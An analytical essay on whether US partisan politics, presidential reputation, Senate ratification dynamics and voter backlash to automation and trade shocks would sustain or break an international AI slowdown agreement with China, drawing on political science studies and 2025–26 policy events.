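Partisan loyalty may make voters less likely to punish a president who breaks a good agreement. In *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, an interview about her 2025 book, Myrick (2026) describes an experiment with 4,000 Americans before the 2024 election. Half imagined Kamala Harris as president and half imagined Trump, and all read how that president handled a crisis with an adversary. People tended to approve of a policy from their own party's president and disapprove of the same policy from the other party's. If voters judge broken agreements this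 way too, even the president who signed one could abandon it without losing much support in their own party.

Some fears about polarization have not held up. *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry* (Myrick and Wang, 2024) found no robust evidence that rivals became more hostile to the United States after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Myrick also points out that American parties disagree less about foreign policy than parties in many other democracies, including Taiwan and South Korea. Both make chips or memory that a slowdown agreement would have to control, so a change of party in either could also disrupt the agreement.

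### Would a shared danger unite the parties?

Supporters of an agreement who hope that the danger of superintelligence would unite the parties, as the Soviet threat supposedly did in the Cold War, will find only limited support in past crises. In *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021), Myrick found some evidence in congressional speeches that past crises made the parties talk more alike about an adversary, but many recent crises coincided with greater division. In Gallup polls, crises narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' approval of the president, but only briefly.

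In her third study, 2,500 Americans received intelligence reports about threats from China. The two parties' attitudes toward China moved closer together when the warning came from nonpartisan experts and further apart when the same warning came from partisan leaders. Neither version made people like the other party more.

Other researchers repeated the experiment in September 2023 and added warnings from Biden. This time the warnings made both Democrats and Republicans more supportive of tough policies toward China, whoever gave them. By then the parties largely agreed that China was a threat, which may explain the difference. But they agreed on restricting trade and scientific exchange with China, while a slowdown agreement would need closer contact.

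All these experiments concern a foreign enemy. Their results may not apply to dangerous AI, because American companies are among those building it. The finding about messengers probably has the best chance of applying. If it does, a warning about superintelligence is more likely to reach both parties when neither party's leaders deliver it.

### Why a hawk pays less for a treaty

A president's reputation also affects how easily an agreement gets through American politics. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) reports survey experiments in which Americans judged a president's dealings with China. The president was either a hawk, who favours military strength, or a dove, who favours diplomacy, and either made a peaceful gesture or left things as they were. The gesture raised disapproval of the dove by 35 points and of the hawk by 12, according to Good Authority.

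Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), explain why senators might react in the same way. In their model, each politician weighs spending at home against power abroad:

*U* = (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*)

Here *m* is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military, *f* is the rival's share, and *g* measures how much the politician cares about power abroad. Hawks have a higher *g* than doves.

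Suppose, with invented numbers, that both countries spend 10% and a treaty would cut both to 5%. A president with *g* = 0.4 scores 1.10 without the treaty, 1.15 with it if the rival complies and 1.08 if the rival cheats. This president will sign only if compliance looks likely, so senators can take reassurance from the signature. A dove with *g* = 0.225 scores 1.013 without the treaty and 1.025 with it even if the rival cheats. The dove would sign either way, so senators learn nothing about the rival from the signature.

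A dovish president therefore needs an endorsement from a senator who knows the subject and is hard to please, and that senator can demand concessions in return. Kreps and colleagues call these concessions a "ratification premium". They usually take the form of military spending that the treaty does not limit. Barack Obama promised to modernise America's nuclear weapons to get New START through the Senate. Senator Jon Kyl, the Republican who bargained hardest over modernisation, voted against the treaty anyway.

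| Treaty | Signed by | Senate vote | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Kennedy (Democrat) | 80–19 | 76% |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Nixon (Republican) | 88–2 | 98% |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Reagan (Republican) | 93–5 | 91% |
| START I, 1991 | George H. W. Bush (Republican) | 93–6 | 88% |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Clinton (Democrat) | 48–51 | 7% |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | 71–26 | 32% |

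These figures come from Kreps and colleagues. Republican support was lowest for the two most recent treaties in the table, but the period alone does not explain this, since every Republican who voted on George W. Bush's 2002 arms treaty with Russia approved it. Obama held the New START vote after the 2010 midterm elections but before the new Congress arrived, and *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) argues that this timing gave a few moderate Republicans the political cover to vote yes.

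Even that level of Republican support would not be enough in an evenly divided Senate. If all 50 Democrats and 32% of the 50 Republicans voted for a slowdown treaty, it would get 66 votes, one short of the 67 needed if every senator voted.

The model also raises a problem for the advice that the United States should regulate its own AI companies first and then invite China to match it. A president who had slowed American AI without a deal would look like the dove in the example, and senators might reasonably suspect that this president would sign an agreement even if China planned to cheat. A president known for wanting to win the race would not face this suspicion.

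But a hawkish American president who could easily persuade the Senate might have more trouble persuading Xi Jinping, if Chinese officials think like the Americans in two 2021 experiments. The participants read about a Russian leader who offered to close Arctic bases, and they generally doubted the offer more if the leader was a hawk.

### What the 2025 handover changed

Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The order had required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the ceiling in the MIRI draft, and to share their safety test results. Nine days later, McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argued that binding limits would only let other nations catch up or race ahead. They cited a European-led convention on AI and human rights, which Biden's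 administration had recently signed, as an example of aspirational principles with no clear way to carry them out.

In February, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States then refused to sign the summit's declaration, which about sixty countries, including China, had signed. Party politics in Washington cannot fully explain the refusal, because Britain's Labour government also refused to sign.

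In May, the Commerce Department rescinded Biden's "diffusion rule" two days before it was due to take effect (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*). The rule would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. In June, the department changed the name of the AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

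Some of these reversals were more serious than others. The renamed institute went on testing models, including Chinese ones. But the lost reporting requirement and chip rule would have helped a slowdown agreement, which depends on governments knowing who is training what and where the chips are. Biden had made both by executive action, so Trump could end them without asking Congress.

Policy kept changing even when one party was in charge. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. It reversed that decision in July and said in December that it would allow sales of a much more powerful chip. A Chinese negotiator would have seen American chip policy change direction twice in nine months under the same president.

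### A president who talks and refuses

During 2026 the administration moved toward talks on AI safety. Trump agreed to them in Beijing in May, and by July Axios' *First look* reported that his administration "just came around to the idea of AI safety". By mid-September, fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for his next meeting with Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

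Trump's public statements went the other way. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) summed up his attitude that month as "all gas, no brakes" and called consensus on federal AI regulation almost unimaginable in 2026. *Transcript* (Sargent, 2026), a podcast from the left-leaning magazine The New Republic, said Trump was also undercutting Republicans who wanted to look concerned about AI before the midterms.

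The contrast between Trump's public statements and his administration's diplomacy was sharpest in the week of Xi's visit to Washington. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", the Department of Justice. That same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disclosed that Washington had proposed a system for notifying China of AI incidents that affect national security.

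Roytburg takes this as a sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy are not fully consistent. They may conflict less than they seem to, because a system for reporting accidents does not limit anyone's AI. A president can want both a warning channel and a race, as the Cold War leaders did. The talks and November's understanding on military AI show that Trump will deal with China on AI, but neither shows that he would accept a cap.

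Trump's hostility to limits on AI could still make a deal easier if he changed his mind. The ratification model suggests that few senators would suspect him of signing an AI agreement out of a general wish to restrain the industry.

### Where the parties stand in December 2026

Republicans disagree among themselves about AI. *How AI Is Splitting the Right* (Nicastro, 2026) and *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) both describe AI as dividing conservatives. One group wants to build as fast as possible with few rules, while a second, populist group distrusts the technology companies. In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican populist, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory government testing of the most advanced models.

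A third group cares mostly about China. Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a research group long sceptical of arms control, criticise Trump's own strategy documents for playing down the threat from Beijing. They argue that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. In their view, courts would make American companies obey the agreement, while the Chinese Communist Party could ensure that its own companies did not.

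One-sided compliance is a real danger, which is why both MIRI and the AI Futures Project put so much weight on inspections. Dodge and Hochberg reply that nobody can inspect or cap computing hours, model weights or talent. But they also want strict export controls on chips, cloud access and "the chips already in the wild". Enforcing those controls would require much of the tracking they call impossible, though it would not require China's cooperation. Their argument is stronger against capping what AI may do than against counting chips.

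Democrats have been slower to take a position. In September, *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'* (Winsor, 2026) reported that overwhelming majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted tougher rules for AI. Yet Democratic leaders seemed reluctant to push for them, except to some extent on data centers. Their victory in the November midterms gives them more power to investigate AI companies and block bills the industry wants. But an agreement with China was not a major question in the campaign, so the result does not settle what they should do about one.

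### What the industry's money bought

Kate Gage of the Higher Ground Institute, a progressive nonprofit, reports in *The AI Factions* (2026) that political groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the midterms. Groups that wanted stronger safeguards spent $44.4 million of that, and groups that wanted fewer rules spent $27.9 million.

Leading the Future is the main pro-industry network. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. The network argues that regulation helps China and that a single federal law should override the states' AI laws. It has separate arms for supporting Democrats and Republicans, which suggests that its donors would rather have allies in both parties than rely on one.

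Those three gifts total $75 million, far more than the spending Gage counts for the whole pro-industry side. Gage counts only money spent independently for or against candidates, so some of the difference may have been spent on other things. Any money left over could go into the 2028 campaign, in which Americans will choose the president who might sign an agreement in 2029.

The industry's opponents did well. Two populist groups campaigned against eleven candidates, all of whom lost. Voters in ten states went against the industry on 40 of 41 local ballot measures about data centers. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice.

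These results are less decisive than they look. The groups may have picked opponents who were already in trouble. The exit poll asked about AI and data centers in one question, and someone who votes against a local data center because of electricity bills or noise may have no view on superintelligence. Still, the results probably make senators less afraid of the industry's money, which any treaty limiting AI companies would have to overcome.

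### The race for 2028

Vance has the most visible AI record among the likely Republican candidates, and he has been changing his tone. In Paris in 2025, he spoke against AI safety on behalf of the administration. Axios reports that he also read *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario. In *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, Galbraith (2026) describes his more recent stance as a "half-skeptical act" that other Republicans might copy.

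Political Wire's *Fight Rages in GOP as Vance Embraces Populist Message* (2026) quotes a December Washington Post report on the fight over the Republican Party's identity after Trump. Vance supports economic populism, while others want to return to free markets and small government. The winner will help decide whether Republicans treat AI companies as national champions or as a threat to workers, though the fight is not specifically about AI. A populist might accept limits on those companies and still refuse to let Chinese inspectors into American data centers.

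The Democratic field is even harder to predict. Gavin Newsom, the California governor long considered a likely presidential contender, vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one the next year. He has been willing to regulate AI, within limits the industry can tolerate.

### Is AI a partisan issue yet?

The best evidence that party conflict has not made the United States a less reliable partner on AI is a Senate vote in July 2025. Senators voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. Voters in both parties support tougher rules, the AI industry funds both parties, and the deepest public disagreement about AI is among Republicans.

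However, Trump reversed Biden's AI policies within months of taking office, and his supporters may adopt his public position on AI as their own. Democrats' good results in November also give them a reason to make AI a campaign issue. Congress has passed no general law on advanced AI that would hold both parties to a common position.

Agreement between Republicans and Democrats can also work against a slowdown. Myrick lists technological competition with rival powers among the causes that still unite the parties. A senator can support safety testing at home, oppose special favours for AI companies and still want to beat China, without supporting a joint cap.

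AI is therefore probably not a partisan issue yet, but an international agreement on it could quickly become one, as the Iran deal did. Myrick recalls that people in Obama's White House first expected moderate Republicans to support that deal. But as the 2016 Republican primary approached, Republicans in Congress had good reason to attack whatever Obama signed.

If AI stays outside the party fight until 2029, Senate ratification is possible. With an evenly divided Senate and every Democrat in favour, a president would need 17 Republicans. A Republican president with a record of promoting AI could probably win those votes with fewer concessions than a Democrat, though populists and China hawks could still object to inspectors. Senators would also ask for something in return. For nuclear treaties, they usually asked for spending on weapons the treaty did not cover, and Moscow does not seem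 to have objected. An AI agreement would leave less room for such trades. If senators demanded a new military data center exempt from inspections, for example, granting it would destroy the agreement.

If AI has become partisan by then, a president would probably use an executive agreement or a political commitment. That would avoid the two-thirds vote, but Kreps and colleagues note that even agreements without formal ratification may need ordinary majorities in Congress to carry out their terms. A cap on private companies' training runs would almost certainly need a law. An opposition that won either chamber in the 2030 midterms could refuse to renew the inspectors' budget, and an opposition candidate who won in 2032 could end the agreement on the first day in office.

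## What have past job losses to machines and trade done to politics?

An automation shock could elect a US president hostile to an AI agreement even if most voters had no opinion about the agreement. AI's effects on work are too recent to show whether this would happen, but researchers have measured how people voted after earlier shocks from industrial robots, Chinese imports and banking crises. These shocks generally moved votes towards the nationalist right, often by only a percentage point or two. There is much less evidence that those votes then ended treaties.

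### Isolating one cause

A town that loses its factories usually differs from its neighbours in other ways that could explain its votes. It may have older residents, fewer graduates or a long-standing distrust of the capital. Researchers deal with this by comparing places that the same national shock hit unequally because they had specialised in different industries years earlier.

Colantone and Stanig (2016), in *Global Competition and Brexit*, applied this method to Britain's vote in June 2016 to leave the European Union (EU). They worked in five steps:

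1. They recorded the mix of jobs in each of 167 British regions in 1989, before China became a major exporter of manufactured goods.
2. For each industry, they calculated how much British imports from China grew between 1990 and 2007, in euros per British worker in that industry.
3. They multiplied each industry's import growth by the share of a region's workers in that industry, and added up the results to get the region's shock.
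4. They repeated the calculation with China's exports to the United States in place of its exports to Britain, and kept only the part of the British shock that the American figures predicted.
5. They compared the shock with the Leave vote, setting each region only against others in the same part of the country (one Welsh region against another, for example) and allowing for the number of immigrants in each.

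To see how the third step works, suppose that textile imports grew by €2,000 per textile worker and no other imports grew. A region with 20% of its workers in textiles would have a shock of €400 per worker, and a region with 5% would have a shock of €100. The actual average shock was €320 per worker over five years, and shocks ranged from €60 in part of central London to €750 in Leicester, an old textile city.

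The fourth step guards against a hidden common cause. Politicians in London might have neglected some regions and lobbied the EU less hard for tariffs to protect their industries. Those regions would have faced more Chinese imports and might also have resented the establishment, so imports and Leave votes would have risen together without one causing the other. China's sales to the United States do not depend on which British regions London neglected. Statisticians call such a variable an instrument, which is closely tied to the shock and linked to the outcome only through it.

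Leave's vote share was nearly two percentage points higher in regions where the shock from Chinese imports was one standard deviation larger (about €140 per worker). The estimate was almost the same with and without the instrument. In the most agricultural regions the effect was too small to detect, as one would expect if competition from Chinese factories was the cause. The method assumes that places with many textile or electronics workers in 1989 would otherwise have voted like their neighbours, which nobody can check directly.

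Leave won by 51.9% to 48.1%. If the estimate held for the whole country, Leave's share would have been about four points lower without the China shock, and Remain would have won. But the statistical uncertainty range runs from about one and a half to six points, and Remain needed Leave's share to fall by about two. Comparing regions also cannot show what the shock did to the country as a whole.

Colantone and Stanig then matched the regional shocks to a survey of voters taken in the weeks before the referendum. People in harder-hit regions were more likely to favour Leave, even if they worked in services, which did not compete with Chinese imports. Only retired people seemed unaffected. Voters were apparently reacting more to their region's decline than to their own losses, so the political effects of automation could also spread well beyond the people it puts out of work.

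### Chinese imports and American elections

*Importing Political Polarization* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) studied American elections between 2000 and 2016 in much the same way. Its instrument was China's exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. If sales of the same Chinese goods surged in all these countries at once, the cause was probably rising productivity in China, not something specific to the American market.

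One study found that competition from Chinese imports increased polarization in the United States by pushing different places towards opposite political wings. It compared a district more exposed to these imports than three quarters of the others with one more exposed than only a quarter. Between 2002 and 2016, the chance of electing a conservative Republican to the House of Representatives rose by 13 percentage points more in the first district than in the second. Moderate Democrats lost most of the seats that these Republicans gained. In counties where non-Hispanic White people were a minority, liberal Democrats made the gains, again at the expense of moderates.

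The effect on vote shares was much smaller. Republican candidates for Congress did no better overall in exposed districts, but they won more of the close races. Compared with 2000, the Republican presidential candidate did about one point better in the more exposed of two counties in both 2008 and 2016. All these Republican gains are statistically significant only by a loose standard, and Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive". Che and colleagues found in 2016 that exposure to trade with China had hurt Republican presidential candidates. Autor and colleagues reply that this result covers an earlier period, 1992 to 2008, and combines elections with and without a president seeking re-election.

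### Robots

The United States had only about 1.7 industrial robots per thousand workers in 2015, mostly in factories. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) asked whether these robots had helped elect Donald Trump. They calculated how much each local labour market's exposure to robots grew between 2011 and 2015, based on which industries bought them. Then they compared Trump's share of the vote in 3,108 counties with Mitt Romney's in 2012.

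Each extra robot per thousand workers raised Trump's vote share by about 1.3 points. The study's instrument was the local job mix in 1980, which recent economic troubles could not have influenced. A second instrument, based on robot use in ten European countries, became too weak to be informative once the study controlled for all the other differences between places.

Frey and colleagues also calculated how the election would have gone with fewer robots. If exposure to robots had grown 10% less, Trump would have lost Michigan. He would have lost the presidency only if it had grown 95% less, and then by losing Pennsylvania by 0.01 percentage points. Without an instrumental variable, their estimate of the effect was less than half as large, and by the same calculation Trump would have lost only Michigan and still won the presidency. Robots probably helped him, but the evidence that they decided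 the election is weak.

Automation can make one person poorer and a neighbour richer, and comparisons between places hide this. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, therefore measured the exposure of individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They could not rely on voters' current jobs, because a welder who lost a job to a robot and now works as a security guard would wrongly appear unaffected. Instead, they used each person's characteristics and data on the labour market before the robots arrived to predict which occupation that person would have had then. They combined this prediction with how easy each occupation is to automate and how fast robots were spreading in the country.

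More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after Anelli and colleagues allowed for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing social status, traditional values and the effects of globalisation. In a 2019 working paper, the same researchers also found that exposed people were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and less confident that they could influence politics.

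### Banking crises

Most of these shocks built up over years. *Going to extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) looked at sudden ones, using more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies since 1870. Within five years of a banking crisis, far-right parties increased their vote share by an average of 30%, for example from 10% to 13% of the vote. The far left did not gain as much.

The crises weakened governments of every kind. Majorities shrank, parliaments split into more parties, and strikes, riots and demonstrations increased. A slowdown agreement needs repeated approval for budgets, inspections and new limits, so a weak government might struggle to keep it going even if it wanted to.

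Funke and colleagues found little or no such change after ordinary recessions, or after severe slumps that did not involve a banking crisis. Economic hardship alone may therefore not be enough to radicalise voters. Losing an industry may differ from an ordinary recession because the jobs do not come back, but the historical data do not test that explanation.

It is unclear how long the effects last. Cohen-Setton's review for the think tank Bruegel quoted Funke and colleagues' view that the first five years are critical and that most effects disappear within a decade. The same scholars later argued that the boost to the far right was continuing, in *The Financial Crisis Is Still Empowering Far-Right Populists*, published by History News Network. Even a five-year effect would cover at least one American presidential election.

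| Study | Shock | Political effect | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colantone and Stanig | Chinese imports, 167 British regions | Nearly 2 points more for Leave per standard deviation | Uncertain whether it changed the result |
| Autor and colleagues | Chinese imports, US districts and counties | Conservative Republicans 13 points likelier to win House seats; about 1 point more for Republican presidential candidates | Passes only a loose statistical test |
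| Frey and colleagues | Robots, US counties | 1.3 points more for Trump per extra robot per thousand workers | Less than half as large without the instrument |
| Anelli and colleagues | Robots, voters in 13 European countries | More support for the radical right | One cause among several |
| Funke and colleagues | Banking crises, 20 countries | Far-right vote up 30% on its earlier level | Absent after ordinary recessions |

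### Blaming foreigners for the work of machines

In 2016 Trump promised to bring back jobs in mining and manufacturing. Machines had taken many of those jobs, but Frey and colleagues note that he barely mentioned technology. Voters often blame foreigners for jobs lost to machines. The political scientist Nicole Wu reported in 2022 that American workers whose jobs were easier to automate were more likely to oppose free-trade agreements and to want less immigration, even after she accounted for the usual explanations of those views. If this pattern holds for AI, anger about lost jobs would help parties that distrust international commitments.

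The Brexit vote fits this pattern. People in regions with more Chinese imports had slightly more negative views of immigration, yet regions with more immigrants were, if anything, less likely to vote Leave. Colantone and Stanig think this fits the idea that immigrants became scapegoats for an economic decline with other causes, though they avoid claims about voters' psychology. The published version of their article (Colantone and Stanig 2018) adds an exception, which is that Leave did better in regions with more immigrants from countries that had recently joined the EU.

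Voters had some reason to blame the EU for closed factories, because it set Britain's tariffs on Chinese goods. But the EU had not caused China's rise. An international agreement can therefore lose support over a harm it did little to cause.

A slowdown agreement would be particularly vulnerable to this kind of blame because its main partner would be China. Autor and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found members of Congress from districts more exposed to Chinese imports were more likely to support bills rebuking China. China was the competitor in those cases, but whether job losses from AI would have the same effect depends on whether voters connect AI with China or with American companies.

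Some evidence suggests that people do notice the role of machines in job losses. In a 2014 survey of out-of-work Americans aged 25 to 54, 35% said that technology replacing jobs was at least a minor reason they were out of work, and 32% said the same of jobs going overseas.

Informing people about automation may not change their policy views much. In three survey experiments, the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers how automation was affecting jobs. The workers came to see automation as a bigger threat, but their views on trade, immigration and welfare hardly moved. This suggests that hostility to trade does not come simply from a mistake about the cause of job losses, though a few paragraphs in a survey may be too weak to undo years of campaigning. So a government could not count on a public information campaign to protect an AI agreement.

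### Winners, culture and welfare

New technology also creates satisfied voters. The political scientists Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll followed British workers from 1997 to 2017 and found that digital technology raised the pay of workers with a middling or high level of education. These workers then became more likely to vote and to support the governing party. Gallego and her colleagues see them as a stabilising force that studies of the "left behind" overlook. The political effect of AI would depend partly on whether it benefits ordinary workers in a similar way.

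Many scholars put more weight on culture. The political scientist Diana Mutz argued in 2018 that people who switched to Trump were reacting to a threat to their group's status, not to their own financial hardship. This conflicts less with the import studies than it appears to, because British voters reacted to regional decline whether or not it affected them personally. A shock can also influence votes by changing cultural attitudes. When Colantone and Stanig added attitudes to immigration to their analysis, the import shock no longer predicted who would vote Leave, but the shock itself had worsened those attitudes. Autor and colleagues draw on economic theories in which hard times strengthen people's attachment to a racial or national group, and politicians then exploit that attachment.

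The political scientist Yotam Margalit pointed out in 2019 that a shock can be large enough to decide a close election and still explain only a small part of why people support populists. For example, in the two Welsh regions that Colantone and Stanig compare, the import shock predicts a Leave vote about 4.5 points higher in Gwent Valleys than in the Cardiff area, but the actual gap was 16 points. Across Britain, education was a much stronger predictor of the Leave vote than imports. The Leave vote was about five points lower in regions where the share of graduates was one standard deviation higher.

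Researchers disagree about whether welfare spending reduces the backlash. The economist Thiemo Fetzer concluded in 2019 that cuts to British benefits after 2010 increased support for the anti-EU UK Independence Party (UKIP) enough that Remain might have won the 2016 referendum without the cuts. That same year, the political scientist Jane Gingrich found mixed evidence on whether government responses to automation changed how the affected workers voted.

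Governments may find it easier to compensate people for job losses from automation than from trade, because firms that buy robots tend to be successful, whereas Chinese imports wiped out whole industrial districts. In a Bocconi University article, Colantone said that such firms create resources that governments could redistribute. Stanig told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that the decline of trade unions may help explain why economic distress now turns people to the right. He and his colleagues were still collecting the data to test this.

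### From a vote to an exit

Several teams have linked economic shocks to votes, using different methods in different countries. The link from those votes to leaving an international agreement is much weaker, and Brexit is the only clear case. In a review of research on the backlash against globalisation, Colantone, Ottaviano and Stanig (2021) describe the first step back in European economic integration since the 1950s and a stall in the World Trade Organization.

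Brexit happened without an anti-EU party ever winning power. UKIP received almost 13% of the vote in 2015 but only one seat in Parliament. Its rise still helped persuade the Conservative prime minister, David Cameron, to promise a referendum, which he expected to win. The leaders of the other main parties campaigned for Remain, as did 18 of the 24 ministers in his cabinet and the heads of 36 of the 100 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, but voters chose to leave. A slowdown agreement would probably have much less support from business, because it would restrict what companies could sell.

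Competition from low-wage countries affected all of western Europe, and nationalist parties also gained votes in the French and German regions that faced more of it, but Britain is the only member state to have left the EU. Marine Le Pen, the French nationalist leader, dropped her plan to leave the euro after losing the 2017 election. Britain had an older dispute over membership, including a referendum in 1975, and a prime minister willing to hold another.

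The clearest American example is the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a twelve-country trade agreement. Trump withdrew the United States from it on January 23, 2017, three days after taking office. But Congress had never approved it, and Hillary Clinton had also come out against it, so the United States might have abandoned it whoever won the 2016 election. Economic shocks can also influence policy without changing who is in power. Autor and colleagues cite research showing that import competition made House members of both parties more likely to vote for protectionist bills, especially members in competitive seats.

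Job losses may matter more for an AI agreement indirectly, by helping to elect a leader who withdraws from agreements that have little to do with jobs. Trump left the Iran deal, the INF Treaty and Open Skies, none of which had much to do with manufacturing. In a separate calculation, Autor and colleagues found that a China shock half as large would have given Clinton Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan, and the presidency. If they are right, Chinese imports helped end the Iran deal, though probably few voters in those states were thinking about nuclear policy. But Trump won the three states by a combined total of about 78,000 votes, so many other influences were also large enough to change the result.

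In four of the seven American presidential elections from 2000 to 2024, the candidates were less than two percentage points apart in the state that decided the outcome. If one voter in a hundred switches from one candidate to the other, the gap changes by two points, so a shock of the size that Frey and colleagues or Autor and colleagues measured could plausibly change who becomes president. Such a shock would threaten a slowdown agreement only if the candidates disagreed about keeping it.

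Britain's exit was also slow. It left the EU on January 31, 2020, more than three and a half years after the referendum. In that time it had three prime ministers and two general elections, and Parliament rejected the terms of departure three times. The EU's treaty sets a notice period of two years, and the other members agreed to extend it. An American president could take the United States out of a slowdown agreement without a referendum or a vote in Congress, and Finke suggests a notice period of only four months for such an agreement.

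## Would public anger over AI and jobs support an agreement or break it?

Voters hurt by imports and robots often turned against trade deals and the European Union, which had done little to cause their losses. People angry about losing work to AI might defend a slowdown agreement, because it would limit AI itself. But they would do so only if they saw a cap on training runs as protecting their jobs, and most campaigns against AI so far have had other aims.

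### How many jobs has AI taken?

Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if they had kept growing at their 2005–19 pace. The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap arose because employers hired fewer people rather than laying workers off. The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

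The best evidence that AI is involved comes from the payroll records of millions of American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) compared workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI can do much of the work with workers of the same age in less exposed occupations. By June 2026, employment in the exposed group was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group. The researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of job losses across the whole economy. The gap remained when they left out technology firms and allowed for interest rates and remote work. But it shrank when they allowed for education, and some of it began before generative AI. They treat the gap as an early indicator and do not claim to have proved that AI caused it.

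Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same effect in the government's household survey and did not find it. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not increase significantly either. The two results can both be true, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop counts as employed.

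Researchers also disagree about whether AI's effect shows up in jobs or in pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found an effect on employment but not on base pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) found the reverse in 321 occupations. Real wage growth declined by 6.7% after 2023 in the occupations that used AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. They estimate the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or roughly $4,800 each.

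Few workers say that AI has cost them a job. In the summer of 2026, the polling firm YouGov asked 1,250 American workers on behalf of Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, "Since 2023, have you lost a job due to AI", giving the automation of their tasks as an example. About 3% said yes and 95% said no, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). The question did not cover people who were never hired, and most of the evidence of AI's effect on jobs concerns them. Unlike a worker whose factory closes, a graduate with fifty unanswered applications cannot tell whether to blame AI, interest rates or bad luck, which makes it easy for politicians to supply an explanation.

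AI's effect on jobs is still modest by historical standards. Economists have estimated that competition from Chinese imports eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. That competition shifted the presidential vote in exposed counties by about a point. Even if AI explained the entire white-collar gap, which is unlikely, it would have eliminated fewer jobs so far than Chinese imports did.

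Plan A assumes a far larger job loss. If 8% of all Americans had paid work in 2036–37, about 27 million people would be working, compared with roughly 163 million today. That loss of 136 million jobs would be about ninety times the white-collar gap of 2026, and nobody has measured how voters behave after a loss that large.

### What people tell pollsters

Far more people fear losing work to AI than have lost work to it. A Pew Research Center survey, summarised by the podcast host Wiblin, found that 56% of the American public was highly concerned about job losses from AI, compared with 25% of AI experts. Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* describes King's College London putting similar questions to the British public, including separate samples of young people, students and employers. Gallup and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits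 on AI, have asked Americans about slowing it down.

| Poll | People asked | What they were asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% in favour; 9% preferred speed |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Building superhuman AI only once it is proven safe and controllable, or never | 64% in favour |
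| Pew, 2024 | 5,410 US adults | AI leading to job losses | 56% highly concerned |
| King's College London | 2,000 UK adults | AI leading to widespread unemployment | 57% expect it |
| Dixon, 2026 | 1,250 US workers | Having lost a job to AI since 2023 | About 3% yes |

The two American polls on slowing AI suggest that a president could sign an agreement without defying public opinion. But neither question mentioned China or possible downsides such as slower growth or a weaker pension fund. About four in five people in the same Gallup poll also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and in a Pew survey that spring, 77% of Americans had an unfavourable view of China. Many voters therefore seem to want slower AI, but also an American lead and little to do with Beijing. A slowdown agreement would slow AI at the expense of the American lead and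 would require dealing with Beijing.

People's jobs may have little to do with their views on AI regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences with 14,239 observations, found that these views were closely related to how risky people considered AI, and also to their income. Occupation made no significant difference, and left-right ideology made little. The ideology result fits the view that AI has not yet become a partisan issue, but the occupation result means that workers in threatened occupations won't necessarily support limits on AI.

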